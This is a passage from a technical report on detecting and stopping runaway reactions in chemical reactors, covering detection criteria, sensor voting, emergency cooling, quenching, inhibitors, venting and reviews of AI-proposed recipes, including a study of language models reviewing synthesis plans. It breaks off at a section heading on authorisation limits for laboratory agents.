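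Accuracy is the main difficulty. If the coolant warms by only 2 °C through the jacket, an error of 0.2 °C in that rise changes the calculated heat by 10 percent. A true accumulation of 27 percent at the end of the feed could then appear as 20 percent. *Key Performance Indicators for Chemical Plants* (2009) found that calculating the adiabatic rise online is accurate enough only with additional temperature sensors. Hessel, Kryk and colleagues adjusted the heat balance to the individual reactor in *Monitoring System for Batch Reactors Using Adaptive Heat Balances*, and their system correctly recognised the faults in pilot-plant tests of an esterification.

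The heat balance also depends on the correct reaction heat. Suppose an AI system has supplied an adiabatic rise of 60 K when the true figure is 150 K, as in the earlier example of a shared error. At the end of the two-hour feed, the balance would indicate that 150 percent of the reactant had reacted. This impossible result exposes the mistake if the software treats it as a fault instead of recording zero accumulation. A heat balance gives no early warning of dangers that do not come from accumulated reactant, such as a steam leak or a decomposition.

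The divergence criterion comes from the mathematics of chaotic systems. It describes a reactor by its temperature and the amount of unreacted material, and asks whether a group of nearly identical states spreads out over time or contracts. For a simple reaction,

divergence = dP/dT − dC/dT − k

where P is the rate at which the reaction heats the mixture, C is the rate at which the jacket cools it, T is the temperature and k is the rate constant. A positive value warns of a runaway. If the cooling fails at the end of the two-hour feed, dC/dT drops to zero and the divergence is 4.6 − 1.1, or 3.5 per hour. After the same failure at the end of the original nine-hour feed, it is close to zero, and that mixture levels off at 95 °C.

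A plant does not normally measure the unreacted material directly. In *On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques*, Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues (1999) reconstructed the reactor's state from a series of past temperatures. They developed the method on simulated data from batch reactors, and Bosch, Strozzi and colleagues (2004) extended it to semi-batch operation in *On-line runaway detection in isoperibolic batch and semibatch reactors*. The method needs no kinetic data for the reaction, which is useful when recipes change often. But it depends on small changes in the temperature signal, where noise has the most effect.

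### The criteria on a real runaway

Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of models for online runaway detection*, tested the divergence criterion and two older ones in a 1.7-litre reaction calorimeter. The Thomas–Bowes criterion raises an alarm when the temperature is rising at an increasing rate. The Hub–Jones criterion also requires the temperature gap between the mixture and the jacket to widen, which helps exclude ordinary heating by the jacket. To cause a runaway, the researchers added methanol to acetic anhydride at 5 °C, at which the two hardly react, warmed the mixture to 70 °C and switched off the temperature control. The mixture peaked at 156 °C six minutes later.

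With the original thresholds of zero, tiny fluctuations set off all three criteria, and the results for the runaway looked almost the same as those for normal heating and cooling. Schmidt and colleagues then raised the thresholds, using data from a test of heating and cooling plain water.

| Criterion | False alarms in the normal run, original thresholds | False alarms in the normal run, raised thresholds | Performance in the runaway, raised thresholds |
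|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas–Bowes | 935 | 246 | 100 of 210 alarms valid |
| Hub–Jones | 824 | 29 | First valid alarm 42 seconds after the control went off |
| Divergence | 2,921 | 5 | First valid alarm 72 seconds before the peak |

The divergence criterion ended up with the fewest false alarms of the three, but it responded only after 80 percent of the time to the peak had passed. Hub–Jones responded more than five minutes before the peak but gave 29 false alarms in a normal run. Neither result would be acceptable for a trip that destroys a batch. The researchers did not filter the data, and filtering would probably reduce the false alarms but add delay. On older data from a 100-litre reactor, the divergence criterion gave no false alarms in normal operation, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the equipment and the signal. The calorimeter results apply to reactions of similar speed,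 and a slower runaway might leave more time.

### Voting among sensors

A faulty sensor can make any trigger fail, so plants install several sensors and combine their signals by voting. Either sensor can cause a trip in a one-out-of-two arrangement, while a two-out-of-three arrangement requires at least two to agree.

| Voting rule | If one sensor sticks at a low reading | If one sensor sticks at a high reading |
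|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | Runaway missed | False trip |
| One-out-of-two | Still trips when needed | False trip |
| Two-out-of-two | Runaway missed | No false trip |
| Two-out-of-three | Still trips when needed | No false trip |

Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one fault of either kind, so it is popular where missed and false trips are both expensive. It does not protect against a second fault. Once one sensor has stuck low, both of the others must work for the trip to act. Voting also does little against a cause that affects every sensor, such as the same deposit on all the thermowells, which limits the reliability a plant can claim for it.

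Requiring sensors to agree before a trip is a poor rule when the danger is local. At Shell's Rhineland refinery in Germany, a hydrogenation reactor can develop a hot spot in one part of its catalyst bed while the rest stays normal. The old probes measured only near the reactor wall. *How Reactive Hazard Assessment and New Reactor Internals Improve Safety* (Wagner-Gillen, 2019) describes replacing them with 20 to 50 thermocouples in each reactor, any one of which can cause a trip. The trip opens a valve that releases the contents to the flare, shuts off feed and heat, and sets the available cooling to maximum.

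With so many sensors, a one-out-of-many rule could cause frequent false trips. The refinery's system ignores any sensor whose electrical signal leaves the permitted range, which indicates a broken wire or a failed transmitter. Wagner-Gillen says this has brought false trips into line with the latest standards, but gives no rate. A thermocouple that drifts upward within the permitted range passes this check and can still shut down the reactor. Ignoring a sensor also leaves part of the bed less closely monitored until someone repairs the sensor.

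Shell Chemical has also been improving a safety instrumented system against runaways for decades. *Lessons Learned* (2023), a conference presentation, traces the system to a runaway in 1994. This was most likely the May 27 explosion at Belpre, Ohio, which killed three workers. According to the U.S. workplace safety regulator, quoted on the history website Pop History Dig, a runaway reaction caused the "catastrophic failure" of a 15,000-gallon (57,000-litre) polymer reactor. The fire destroyed the unit, and the Los Angeles Times' *Blast at Ohio Plant Forces Evacuation* (1994) reported that 1,700 people had to flee.

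Over the following 29 years, several major improvements took the system from SIL 2 to SIL 3, reducing the permitted chance of failure tenfold. A change of that size normally involves the whole chain of sensors, logic and valves, because a better trigger cannot compensate for a valve that sticks. Even a company that knew its reaction well and had every reason to act was still making substantial improvements decades after the accident.

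### The cost of a false trip

A false trip is safer than a missed one but can still cause harm. It may ruin the batch, especially if the emergency action is a quench, and operators must restart the reactor from an unusual condition. Suppose a false trip closes the feed in the two-hour example and cools the vessel from 80 to 50 °C. The reaction now runs eight times more slowly, and much of the accumulated reactant remains. If operators resume the feed before the mixture is warm again, more reactant accumulates, and reheating then sets off a larger reaction than the recipe allows for. Schmidt and colleagues deliberately caused their runaway with much the same sequence, cold feeding followed by heating.

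Frequent false trips also give people a reason to bypass the cutoff, since operators are harder to persuade to leave it on after it has stopped good batches. In one accident described on the hydrogen safety website H2Tools, staff bypassed critical safety devices during a start-up and departed from the written procedure in other ways. A vessel called a residue treater ran away and ruptured, killing two employees, and more than 40,000 residents had to shelter indoors. The summary does not list false trips as a reason for the bypass.

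### Detectors that learn from data

A learned detector is a model trained on examples of normal and dangerous operation. Because it can combine many signals, it can in principle recognise a developing runaway before any one of them crosses a limit. Misicko, Herrero and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Runaway of Chemical Reactors*, trained several models for a batch reactor in which acetic anhydride reacts with water and a fixed-bed reactor (a tube packed with catalyst) in which methanol reacts with oxygen. For each type, they calculated 5,000 cases for training and validation and kept 200 experimental cases for the test.

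A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best overall. It classified 99.4 percent of the batch cases and 98.2 percent of the fixed-bed cases correctly. It missed 1.3 percent of the runaways in the batch reactor and 0.1 percent in the fixed bed, where the two other models missed 11 percent. About 56 of the 200 fixed-bed cases were runaways, so its errors there work out to three or four false alarms among the 144 safe cases.

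These are good results on real experiments, but they do not include a warning time. The model predicts whether a set of overall operating conditions, such as the reaction heat and the strength of the cooling, would lead to a runaway. That makes it better suited to screening a proposed recipe than to following a batch minute by minute. Misicko and colleagues suggest using a related score as a live signal, with an alarm when it reaches 90 percent of the critical value. The plant would then need current values for the inputs, because a model that still uses the design figure for a cooling jacket will not respond when the jacket fouls. The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers rechecked the experimental outcomes against the same kind of classical runaway criteria that had been used to label the training data.

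Li and colleagues measured detection times, but only in a simulated semi-batch polymerisation reactor. They simulated five faults that lead to a runaway, including a fouled jacket, a drifting thermometer and a sticking cooling valve. A time-series neural network detected the fouling 8.7 minutes after it began, while a second type of network took 31 minutes. The best statistical methods took 5 to 5.5 minutes. These times are measured from the start of the fault, so an engineer cannot tell from them how long remained before the peak. The time-series network flagged 86 percent of the readings taken after the fouling began.

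For four of the five faults, that network gave false alarms on less than half a percent of normal readings. For the fifth, an operator's delay in reducing the feed of initiator (the substance that starts the polymerisation), the rate was 16 percent. The strongest statistical method stayed between 1.2 and 2.4 percent. With a reading every ten seconds, that is four to nine false alarms an hour, so a trip would need a confirmation rule to filter them out.

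Thermometer drift is the strongest reason to use a learned detector, because a fixed limit on the drifting thermometer trips late or not at all. Li and colleagues' methods also used pressure, cooling flow and other measurements, and the fastest detected the drift in under three minutes. However, the simulated temperature noise was only about 0.03 °C, and few production reactors are likely to have signals that clean.

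Results on real equipment are less encouraging. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested fault detectors on data from pilot-scale distillation. Average scores were far below those reported for the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard benchmark. Principal component analysis, a simple statistical technique, often matched or beat the more complex models. Distillation is not a runaway reaction, but runaway detectors also have to move from simulated to real signals. *NoBOOM*, a collection of real process data that includes a running process at the chemical company BASF, was created partly because simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement for real data. Real runaways will remain scarce in any such collection because experiments near the onset are highly risky, as Misicko and Gao (2024) point out in *Thermal Runaway of Chemical Reactors*.

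### A detector that can trip but not block

An engineer can work out in advance when a simple limit will act, and the answer stays the same until someone changes the number. A learned detector may respond earlier, but its behaviour on an unfamiliar recipe is hard to predict. This matters especially when an AI system chooses the recipes. A detector trained on nine-hour feeds at 80 °C has no examples of a nine-hour feed at 50 °C, and might treat every such batch as a fault or miss a real fault. Retraining could fix this, but it would also change how the detector responds to the old recipe, so the plant would have to retest it.

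In *Protection of chemical reactors against exothermal runaway reactions*, Schmidt, Biernath and colleagues (2022) argue that fixed limits restrict a plant's productivity and flexibility, and call for an adaptive safety device. However, a device that can raise the limit can also prevent a necessary trip.

Letting the learned detector cause a trip, but never prevent or delay one, can provide some of the benefit. The detector and the simple limit then form a one-out-of-two voting arrangement, so if the detector misses a runaway, the limit still acts as it would have alone. If a trip required both, the arrangement would be two-out-of-two, and an error in the model could disable a working cutoff.

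This arrangement is useful only if the plant leaves the simple limit unchanged. Raising the limit to 100 °C or allowing a faster feed because the detector gives earlier warning would make safety depend on the detector. The connection must also run in one direction, so that a software crash or a bypass of the detector cannot affect the limit. False trips remain a problem, but the plant can make them less disruptive by having the detector trigger a milder action, such as closing the feed, which usually leaves a batch that operators can save. Reaching the simple limit would still trigger a quench.

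## Stopping the reaction: feed cutoff, cooling, quenching, dumping and venting

Closing the feed is usually the first emergency action because it does the least harm to the batch. If the temperature keeps rising, the plant has to remove heat faster, slow the chemistry or let material out of the vessel. The times in the table are rough and depend on the size of the equipment.

| Response | Effect on the heat balance | Time to take effect | What it needs | How it typically fails |
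|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the feed | No heat from new reactant | Seconds for the valve, longer for the heat output to fall | A valve that a spring closes | Too much reactant is already in the vessel |
| Cut the heating | Removes an outside source of heat | Seconds for the valve, minutes for the hot jacket | A valve that a spring closes | The steam valve leaks |
| Full or emergency cooling | Faster heat removal | Minutes | Water, stirring and usually power | Too little cooling surface |
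| Quench with cold liquid | Absorbs heat and dilutes the reactants | Seconds to minutes | Stored liquid, a way to drive it in, stirring | No room, slow delivery or poor mixing |
| Inject an inhibitor | Less heat production | Seconds, once mixed | A pressurised cylinder, stirring | Wrong chemistry or a blocked line |
| Dump the contents | Cools and dilutes them in another vessel | Minutes | A wide outlet and a prepared tank | The outlet blocks |
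| Controlled depressurisation | Boiling removes heat, and gaseous reactants leave | Seconds to minutes | A valve and a flare or scrubber | Froth fills the vent line |
| Rupture disc or relief valve | As above, at a fixed pressure | Almost at once | No power or water | Too small, blocked or too late |

### Closing the feed and cutting the heat

In the two-hour feed example, the valve closed on time, but the reactant was already in the vessel. Gakhar and Carr (2003), in *Alkoxylation Runaway Reaction Incident at Baker Petrolite, Hartlepool*, describe a runaway in a 22-cubic-metre reactor in England in 1999. After several interruptions, operators resumed the propylene oxide feed when the mixture had cooled to 60 °C, too cool for it to react quickly. Over the next two hours the temperature climbed to 100 °C. The operator stopped the feed and applied cooling, then shut the cooling off when the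 pressure began to fall and left the control room. A few minutes later the rupture disc burst and about 3.5 tonnes of material left the reactor, injuring nobody. Gakhar and Carr think so much reactant had accumulated by then that normal cooling alone would probably not have prevented the accident.

The plant already had a trip that blocked the feed below 60 °C. The company raised that limit to 95 °C and fitted orifice plates that hold the feed to 2,000 kg an hour. At those settings, accumulation stays at about 15 percent. A feed cutoff on such a reaction therefore needs a lower temperature limit as well as an upper one.

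Cutting the heating also takes effect slowly, because the jacket and vessel wall stay hot. A tonne of steel 40 degrees hotter than a tonne of organic mixture would still warm the mixture by about eight degrees.

### Full cooling and emergency cooling

Full cooling opens the normal coolant valve completely, which works only if the system has spare cooling capacity. The Health and Safety Executive's *Polymerisation runaway reaction, May 1992* describes a polymerisation that released more heat than operators expected and still ran away after they applied full cooling.

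Rowe's calculation in *Polymerisation Reaction Inhibition* shows that a cooling jacket can be far too small to remove the heat of a runaway reaction. The example is a 36-cubic-metre reactor holding 17.3 tonnes of styrene, with ten times the normal amount of initiator and its condenser out of service. At 150 °C, the runaway would release 1,122 watts per kilogram, or about 19 megawatts in total. Even with coolant 150 °C colder than the mixture, removing that heat would require 324 square metres of cooling surface, but the jacket has 43.

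Emergency cooling uses a separate supply, such as a fire hydrant connected to the jacket, so it can work when a failure of the normal supply has caused the emergency. It still depends on stirring, because the jacket cools only the liquid next to the wall. ESCIS warns that a large, poorly mixed mass behaves for a while as if it had no cooling. Hosing down the outside of a reactor has the same weakness. If the stirrer has failed, nitrogen bubbled in through the bottom outlet can sometimes mix the contents, though ESCIS advises plants to check this in the actual vessel. Coolant that is too cold can freeze the mixture onto the wall, forming a crust that insulates the rest.

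### A quench balance

A quench brings the cold into the mixture itself. Suppose a reactor holds 1,000 kg at 120 °C with a heat capacity of 2.0 kJ/(kg K), and the quench adds 300 kg of water at 20 °C with a heat capacity of 4.2 kJ/(kg K). If no heat enters or leaves, the final temperature is

T = (1,000 × 2.0 × 120 + 300 × 4.2 × 20) / (1,000 × 2.0 + 300 × 4.2) ≈ 81 °C

A reaction whose rate doubles every 10 °C runs about fifteen times more slowly at 81 °C than at 120 °C. But the unreacted material remains, and if it could have warmed the original mixture by 60 °C, it can still warm the larger, quenched mixture by 37 °C, back to about 118 °C. The plant therefore still needs to apply cooling or an inhibitor in the time the quench provides.

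The calculation also leaves out how long it takes to deliver the water. If the reaction is warming the mixture by 10 °C a minute when the quench begins, it is releasing 20,000 kJ a minute. Each kilogram of water absorbs 420 kJ as it warms from 20 to 120 °C. If delivery takes two minutes, the water initially absorbs 63,000 kJ a minute and the temperature falls. Spreading the same amount of water over ten minutes reduces this to 12,600 kJ a minute, so the temperature keeps rising.

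The vessel also needs room for the quench water. Adding 300 litres would overflow a 1,250-litre vessel holding 1,000 litres of mixture, even without the froth that a hot reaction often produces. Cooling Rowe's styrene reactor from 150 °C to 70 °C would take 14.1 tonnes of ethylene glycol at 0 °C, or about 13 cubic metres, and the plant would have to run smaller batches permanently to leave room for it.

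Boiling also limits quenching. Water has a vapour pressure of about 2 bar at 120 °C and more than 15 bar at 200 °C, so a water quench that is safe for one recipe could burst the vessel in a hotter one. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers bulletin *The Agitator Stopped! Now What?* (2023) describes an accident at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, where an operator added solvent to the top of a kettle after the stirrer had stopped, with the batch at about 221 °C. Flammable vapour escaped and exploded. According to the bulletin, solvent can boil violently in a mixture hotter than the solvent's boiling point, and restarting the stirrer can also cause volatile material to vaporise.

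Some quench liquids react with the reactor's contents. Quenching with water would have been disastrous at T2 Laboratories because water reacts with molten sodium to produce hydrogen. Strong acids release heat when they mix with water. In the example above, 420 kJ of this heat per kilogram of water would cancel the cooling and leave the mixture at 120 °C.

The Health and Safety Executive's *Quench Systems* asks companies to show that a quench works for every cause of the emergency. It considers quenching questionable where stirrer failure could cause the runaway, because cooling and dilution both depend on mixing. The stored quench liquid also needs attention because it can freeze or deteriorate.

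### Inhibitors

An inhibitor interferes with the chemistry, so a small amount can be as effective as a large quench, but it has to suit the reaction. *Review on loss prevention of chemical reaction thermal runaway* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists substances that capture free radicals for polymerisations, acids or bases for pH-dependent reactions, and additives that deactivate a catalyst.

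In Rowe's calorimeter tests, injecting tert-butylcatechol at 150 °C reduced the heat output of the styrene reaction from 1,122 to 15 watts per kilogram. The existing jacket could remove that heat with coolant only 15 degrees colder than the mixture. For the full-size reactor, Rowe proposes 414 kg of inhibitor dissolved in 610 kg of styrene, held in a cylinder under 50 bar of nitrogen. The cylinder would empty through a six-inch pipe in about 1.2 seconds without a pump. The reaction continues slowly afterwards, so operators still have to bring the batch under control.

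Mixing is again the weak point. In a one-litre experiment described in *Pilot-Scale Evaluation of the Inhibition of Exothermic Runaway*, Snee and Cusco (2004) switched off the stirrer shortly before injecting the inhibitor. The inhibitor stayed around the end of the injection pipe, and the temperature rose by 29 °C a minute, almost as fast as before.

A runaway reaction can also block the route for the inhibitor. In May 2026, cooling failed on a storage tank of more than 7,000 gallons (26,000 litres) of methyl methacrylate at an aerospace plant in Garden Grove, California. The contents began to polymerise and heat themselves, as they might in a reactor. Baker reports in *GKN under fire as catastrophe averted in California* that fire crews tried to pump in a neutralising agent but found that the solidifying liquid had gummed up the valves. CalMatters (2026) reports that 50,000 people were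 forced from their homes. The tank finally cracked and lost its pressure without exploding. An injection system for such a material has to act while the liquid still flows, and its nozzle has to stay clear even after years without use.

### Dumping and controlled depressurisation

Dumping drops the reactor's contents into a larger tank that holds cold liquid. This solves the problem of free space, and the fall helps mix the contents with the liquid. But ESCIS considers dumping slower and less reliable than adding a quench to the reactor. The outlet has to be wide and clear, and the plant must keep the tank ready. Any material left in the reactor can keep reacting.

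A tank can also quench whatever comes through the relief line. After the 1999 accident, the Hartlepool plant installed a second-hand 74-cubic-metre vessel containing 35 tonnes of water and glycol. The designers assumed that it might receive 18 tonnes of material at 200 °C and required it to stay below 80 °C. They did not allow for two reactors venting at once, which would have required at least twice the volume. In January 2002 a different reaction ran away and sent several tonnes of hot, very viscous liquid into the tank, and Gakhar and Carr report that nothing escaped past it.

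Controlled depressurisation opens a valve before the pressure reaches the relief setting. This lowers the boiling point, so the mixture cools by evaporation. Boiling off 18 kg of methanol removes about 20,000 kJ, enough to cool 1,000 kg of the example mixture by 10 °C. In a refinery hydrocracker, depressurisation also removes the hydrogen used to break up heavy oil. If the valve opens too quickly, the liquid can froth into the vent line. The released gas needs a flare or scrubber with enough capacity. Digital Refining's *Proactively preventing reactor runaway events* treats a sudden rise of 8 °C in a hydrocracker as an excursion, because it roughly doubles the reaction rate, and recommends trying less disruptive actions before depressurising.

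### Relief as the last layer

A rupture disc or a spring-loaded relief valve is valuable as the last layer of protection because it opens by pressure alone, with no sensor, software or power supply. Venting cools the mixture by evaporation, as depressurisation does, and in Snee and Cusco's failed injection the relief system lowered the temperature. But relief works only if vapour leaves faster than the reaction produces it. ESCIS mentions runaways that burst reactors even though the manhole was open.

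Froth makes venting much harder. According to ESCIS, gas can leave through a vent at around 300 metres a second, but a mixture of gas and liquid leaves at only a few metres a second. The disc on the Hartlepool reactor was 0.3 metres across. Gakhar and Carr calculate that, for an accumulation of 40 percent, it should have been 0.7 metres across, which would not have fitted on the vessel. Rowe's styrene reactor would need a vent of 0.59 metres, or 0.19 metres if the inhibitor worked first. An earlier response can therefore make venting feasible, but a designer who fits the smaller vent is relying on the inhibitor to work.

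A relief valve closes again when the pressure drops, which limits the release. A rupture disc stays open once it bursts, and it can burst when nothing is wrong. Sticky product can block either device. Silva adds that catch tanks and scrubbers downstream slow the flow, so engineers have to account for them when they size the vent.

In a plant that makes many products, the designers may not know which reaction the vent will have to handle. Nanchen and Stoessel (2013) point out in *Sizing Emergency Relief Systems for Multipurpose Plants* that designers cannot size the vent for one specific reaction. A more concentrated recipe proposed by an AI system could therefore exceed the relief system's capacity and invalidate the trip limit, and normal operation would not reveal either problem.

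### The time budget

A response has to take effect before the point of no return, after which it can no longer stop the temperature rise:

detection + logic + valve travel + delivery + mixing < time to the point of no return

The right-hand side depends on the response. In the earlier two-hour feed example, the mixture takes nine minutes to heat from the 90 °C trip limit to 120 °C, where it decomposes quickly. Suppose the emergency cooling can remove heat equivalent to 3 °C a minute. The reaction produces heat at that rate at about 100 °C, so the deadline for cooling is 260 seconds after the mixture passes 90 °C. A two-minute water quench, in the same proportions as above, absorbs heat much faster and could still succeed at 110 °C, so its deadline is when the mixture reaches 120 °C. The table combines these deadlines with the earlier 110-second detection delay and assumed times for the other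 steps.

| Step | Emergency jacket cooling | Water quench |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and logic | 110 s | 110 s |
| Valve travel | 10 s | 10 s |
| Delivery | 120 s to fill the jacket and chill the wall | 120 s |
| Mixing | No extra time if the stirrer is running | 30 s |
| Total | 240 s | 270 s |
| Time available | 260 s | 540 s |

The cooling has a margin of only 20 seconds, which a little product on the thermowell could eliminate. The quench has a margin of four and a half minutes, which is too short if a person needs five minutes to notice the alarm, decide and act. ESCIS advises plants to time manual measures in practice, because they generally take much longer than automatic ones.

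The available time is also uncertain. ESCIS notes that impurities, measurement errors and above all catalytic effects can change a calculated TMRad (the time to the peak of a runaway without cooling) as much as a temperature difference of several tens of degrees would. If the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C, an error equivalent to a 20 °C rise would cut the available time to a quarter.

When a plant has several emergency responses, each needs time to work before the next begins. Snee and Cusco set their 340-litre pilot reactor to inject inhibitor at 120 °C and dump its contents at 125 °C. Without cooling, the uninhibited reaction would raise the temperature by those 5 °C in 24 seconds, and the injection alone took about five seconds. Relief would begin roughly three minutes after the reactor reached the dump temperature, which allowed time for the vessel to empty.

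### When "off" is not the safe state

Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but in a reactor it may stop the stirrer and the coolant pump while the reaction continues. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe position for each device. A feed valve should normally close when it loses its air supply, and a cooling valve should open. The choice is harder for a quench valve. If it opens on loss of air, every compressor fault ruins a batch, but a valve that needs air to open must have a reserve supply.

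Stopping the stirrer is a common way to make matters worse. Reactants can separate into layers, and AIChE's *What If Your Agitator Fails* (2018) warns that the temperature readings may then be wrong. Restarting the stirrer can be even more dangerous. In August 1970, a power fault stopped the stirrer in a reactor in Osaka while toluene was running into it. When the stirrer started again 30 minutes later, the layer of unreacted toluene reacted all at once, according to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Explosion on restarting agitation during the sulfonation reaction of toluene*. Another entry in the same database describes an accident four months earlier, also in Osaka, in which a worker found the stirrer stopped during a nitration, closed the feed and restarted it. The worker then remembered the danger and switched it off again, but the reactor exploded soon afterwards.

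Leaving the stirrer off is not always safe either. *Incident During Nitration in a Batch Reactor* (Dixon-Jackson) describes a stoppage that started a slow deflagration, in which a reaction front moved down through the unstirred mass. For a similar accident, the Failure Knowledge Database lists countermeasures including an interlock that closes the feed when the stirrer stops, and cooling to a temperature at which even a sudden restart causes no reaction.

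Shutting down the rest of a site in an orderly way does not remove the hazard in a reactor. *Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended* (2015), from Japan's occupational safety institute, JNIOSH, investigates an accident that began with a steam supply failure and an emergency shutdown. The explosion came about 2 hours and 45 minutes later and killed one worker.

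Stopping the feed to a continuous reactor can also remove cooling. If a stirred tank at 80 °C receives one tank volume of feed at 20 °C every hour, the feed provides cooling equivalent to 1 °C a minute. Closing the feed ends that cooling immediately, while the reactant already in the tank continues to react. Whether closing it helps depends on how much reactant is left and how much heat the jacket can remove.

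Inert gas is another service that a general shutdown should not automatically stop. Nitrogen keeps air away from flammable vapour. If the supply stops while the vessel cools, condensing vapour lowers the pressure and the vessel may suck in air. Where nitrogen also provides emergency mixing, closing its valve stops the mixing too. However, some inhibitors need oxygen to stay active, so a nitrogen atmosphere can weaken them. Rowe found no significant loss of activity for tert-butylcatechol under nitrogen.

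The right response can change during a single batch. While the plant is heating the first ingredients, closing the steam valve may be enough. During the feed, the trip should also close the feed valve and keep the stirrer and cooling running. Once the feed has ended, closing that valve achieves nothing, and a quench or an inhibitor may be the only fast option. By then the vessel is at its fullest, so it may no longer have room for the quench. During a later distillation, the mixture becomes more concentrated as the solvent leaves, and a loss of vacuum can raise the boiling point and the temperature together.

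A safety system that selects its action by stage must identify the batch's current stage. Taking this information from the control system would make the safety system less independent, as with recipe-specific trip limits. Separate measurements of level, stirrer power and feed-valve position can confirm the stage. Where one response is safe at every stage, the safety system can use it throughout and does not need to identify the stage.

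### Small flow reactors and laboratory robots

Laboratory equipment holds far less material. At ESCIS's figure of 2,000 kJ/kg for a violent decomposition, a vial holding 5 grams of reaction mixture contains 10 kJ, while one tonne of the same mixture contains 200,000 times as much. The vial's 10 kJ is about the energy in 2.4 grams of TNT. The mixture would normally release it much more slowly than TNT, but it can still break glass and injure someone nearby.

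Small equipment also loses heat easily. A tube with a 1-millimetre bore has about 4,000 square metres of wall per cubic metre of liquid, compared with 1.2 square metres of jacket per cubic metre of vessel in Rowe's styrene reactor. Heat from the middle of the tube reaches the wall within seconds, so a reaction that would run away in a tank may stay under control in a tube. The first part of the tube is the most dangerous because the reactants are fresh there, and ESCIS warns of local hot spots.

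Stopping the pumps leaves reactive liquid in the tube. Switching them to clean solvent pushes it out, but this takes at least ten minutes in a 10-millilitre tube at 1 millilitre a minute, and a blockage would prevent it. ESCIS notes that unreacted material leaving a continuous reactor only moves the thermal problem to the next tank. If an AI system chooses a temperature too low for the reaction to finish in the tube, a ten-hour run at that flow rate collects 600 millilitres of unfinished mixture in a flask that may have no cooling or temperature sensor.

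Laboratory robots often have no separate safety instrumented system. The only automatic protection may be an over-temperature switch on the heater, which does not stop a reaction that heats itself. Vials also cool slowly after the heater switches off, because a 2-kilogram aluminium block stores more than seven times as much heat per degree as the contents of 24 vials holding 5 grams each. If a model wrote the recipe, all 24 vials may contain the same mistake.

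A robot's emergency stop is usually meant to protect people from the moving arm. If it cuts power to the whole bench, it can also stop the stirrers and the chiller, and leave the arm unable to lift the vials off the hot block. A separate stop circuit for the arm would leave stirring and cooling on. For small quantities, a shield, a working fume hood and a strict limit on the amount in each vial may protect people better than a miniature quench system, because these protections don't depend on detecting a problem first.

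## Checks between the AI system and the equipment

A plant or laboratory can also stop an unsuitable setting before it reaches a valve. People or software can review the recipe, run it in a simulation, correct individual commands during the reaction, or take control away from the AI system when the reactor gets too close to a limit. Each check relies on an assumption and can fail without any visible fault if that assumption is wrong.

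| Check | Input | Decision | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before execution | The recipe, and records of materials and equipment | Approve, ask a person or reject | The records are correct and cover every condition that matters |
| Simulation before execution | The recipe, the reactor's current state and a model of the reaction | Run the recipe or send it back | The model is accurate, including for likely faults |
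| Real-time filter | The AI system's next command and the estimated state of the reactor | Pass the command or change it | A safe command still exists, and the valves carry it out |
| Supervisor with a backup controller | The estimated state of the reactor | Leave the AI system in control or switch to the backup | The backup can still recover the reactor from that state |

### Review before execution

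*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models review a chemical synthesis before a laboratory runs it. The study took procedures from 34 publications and prepared three versions of the laboratory's records for each, differing in a single record, which gave 102 cases. One procedure, for example, calls for 120.5 mL of a magnesium reagent. If the batch certificate gives a concentration of 0.48 mol per litre, that volume contains the right amount and the reviewer should approve the run. If the certificate omits the concentration, the reviewer should escalate by asking a person for it. If the certificate gives 0.20 mol per litre, the volume contains only 42 percent of the amount needed and the reviewer should reject the plan.

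The researchers compared three workflows, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In the simplest, one model reads the whole case. The second, ChemConsensus, is a committee of specialist agents for toxicity, fire, equipment and other subjects. In the third, ChemTriage, a cheaper model lists each requirement next to the record that supports it. If an explicit requirement fails, the review ends and the result is final. Otherwise, a stronger model usually repeats the review from the original documents.

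| Workflow | Average accuracy over the three verdicts | Sound plans approved | Missing facts escalated | Conflicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 59.8% | 15.6% | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| Committee | 47.3% | 51.7% | 14.3% | 75.9% |
| ChemTriage | 71.3% | 38.2% | 84.8% | 90.9% |

Random guessing would score 33 percent. The most dangerous error is to approve a plan that the records do not support, and ChemTriage was no better than the single model at avoiding it. On the 64 such cases that both completed, ChemTriage made the error six times and the single model four times, a difference that could easily be chance. ChemTriage's higher average comes mainly from approving more of the sound plans, though it still held back more than 60 percent of them. The single model escalated 81 percent of the sound plans, almost the same share as for plans with a missing fact, so the human reviewer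 could learn very little from an escalation. People who receive many needless escalations may start to approve them without looking.

The committee's results also show how ordinary program code can override a correct judgement. In one case, the laboratory had assigned smaller amounts of three reagents and a lower temperature than the published procedure required, and half the reaction time. The model acting as arbiter rejected the plan and listed two reasons. A fixed rule then combined the committee's findings into a verdict, discarding any objection that lacked a valid link to a specific record and approving the plan if no objections remained. When Zhang and colleagues replayed this step with the arbiter's verdict set to approve, escalate and reject in turn, the rule approved the plan every time.

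Another version kept the arbiter's objections. On a small set of development cases, it reduced unsupported approvals from three in six to one in six but raised needless holds from one in four to three in four. Designers should choose a default of this kind as carefully as they choose a valve's safe position, and the plan should be held if a reviewer crashes or its findings disappear.

The models read numbers well, answering correctly in 94 to 98 percent of cases when asked about one quantity at a time, but they did worse at judging what a record proves. ChemTriage approved a high-pressure experiment because the laboratory had an autoclave, although no record confirmed the required pressure and temperature settings. A record that a jacketed reactor is available would be equally weak evidence that its jacket can remove the heat released during a two-hour feed.

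A second review by a related model may add little. ChemTriage and the single model were both wrong on 19 cases, and gave the same wrong verdict on 18 of them. In a separate test, the researchers repeated an identical review three times, and about 11 percent of the cases received different verdicts.

These reviewers compare a plan with a published procedure, so they are unlikely to find a hazard that the procedure omits, such as the second reaction at T2. For the two-hour feed described earlier, the list of requirements would need an entry such as "measured accumulation below 27 percent". The correct verdict would then be to escalate the plan if there were no calorimeter data, and to reject it if the measured accumulation were 40 percent.

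### Authorisation limits for laboratory agents

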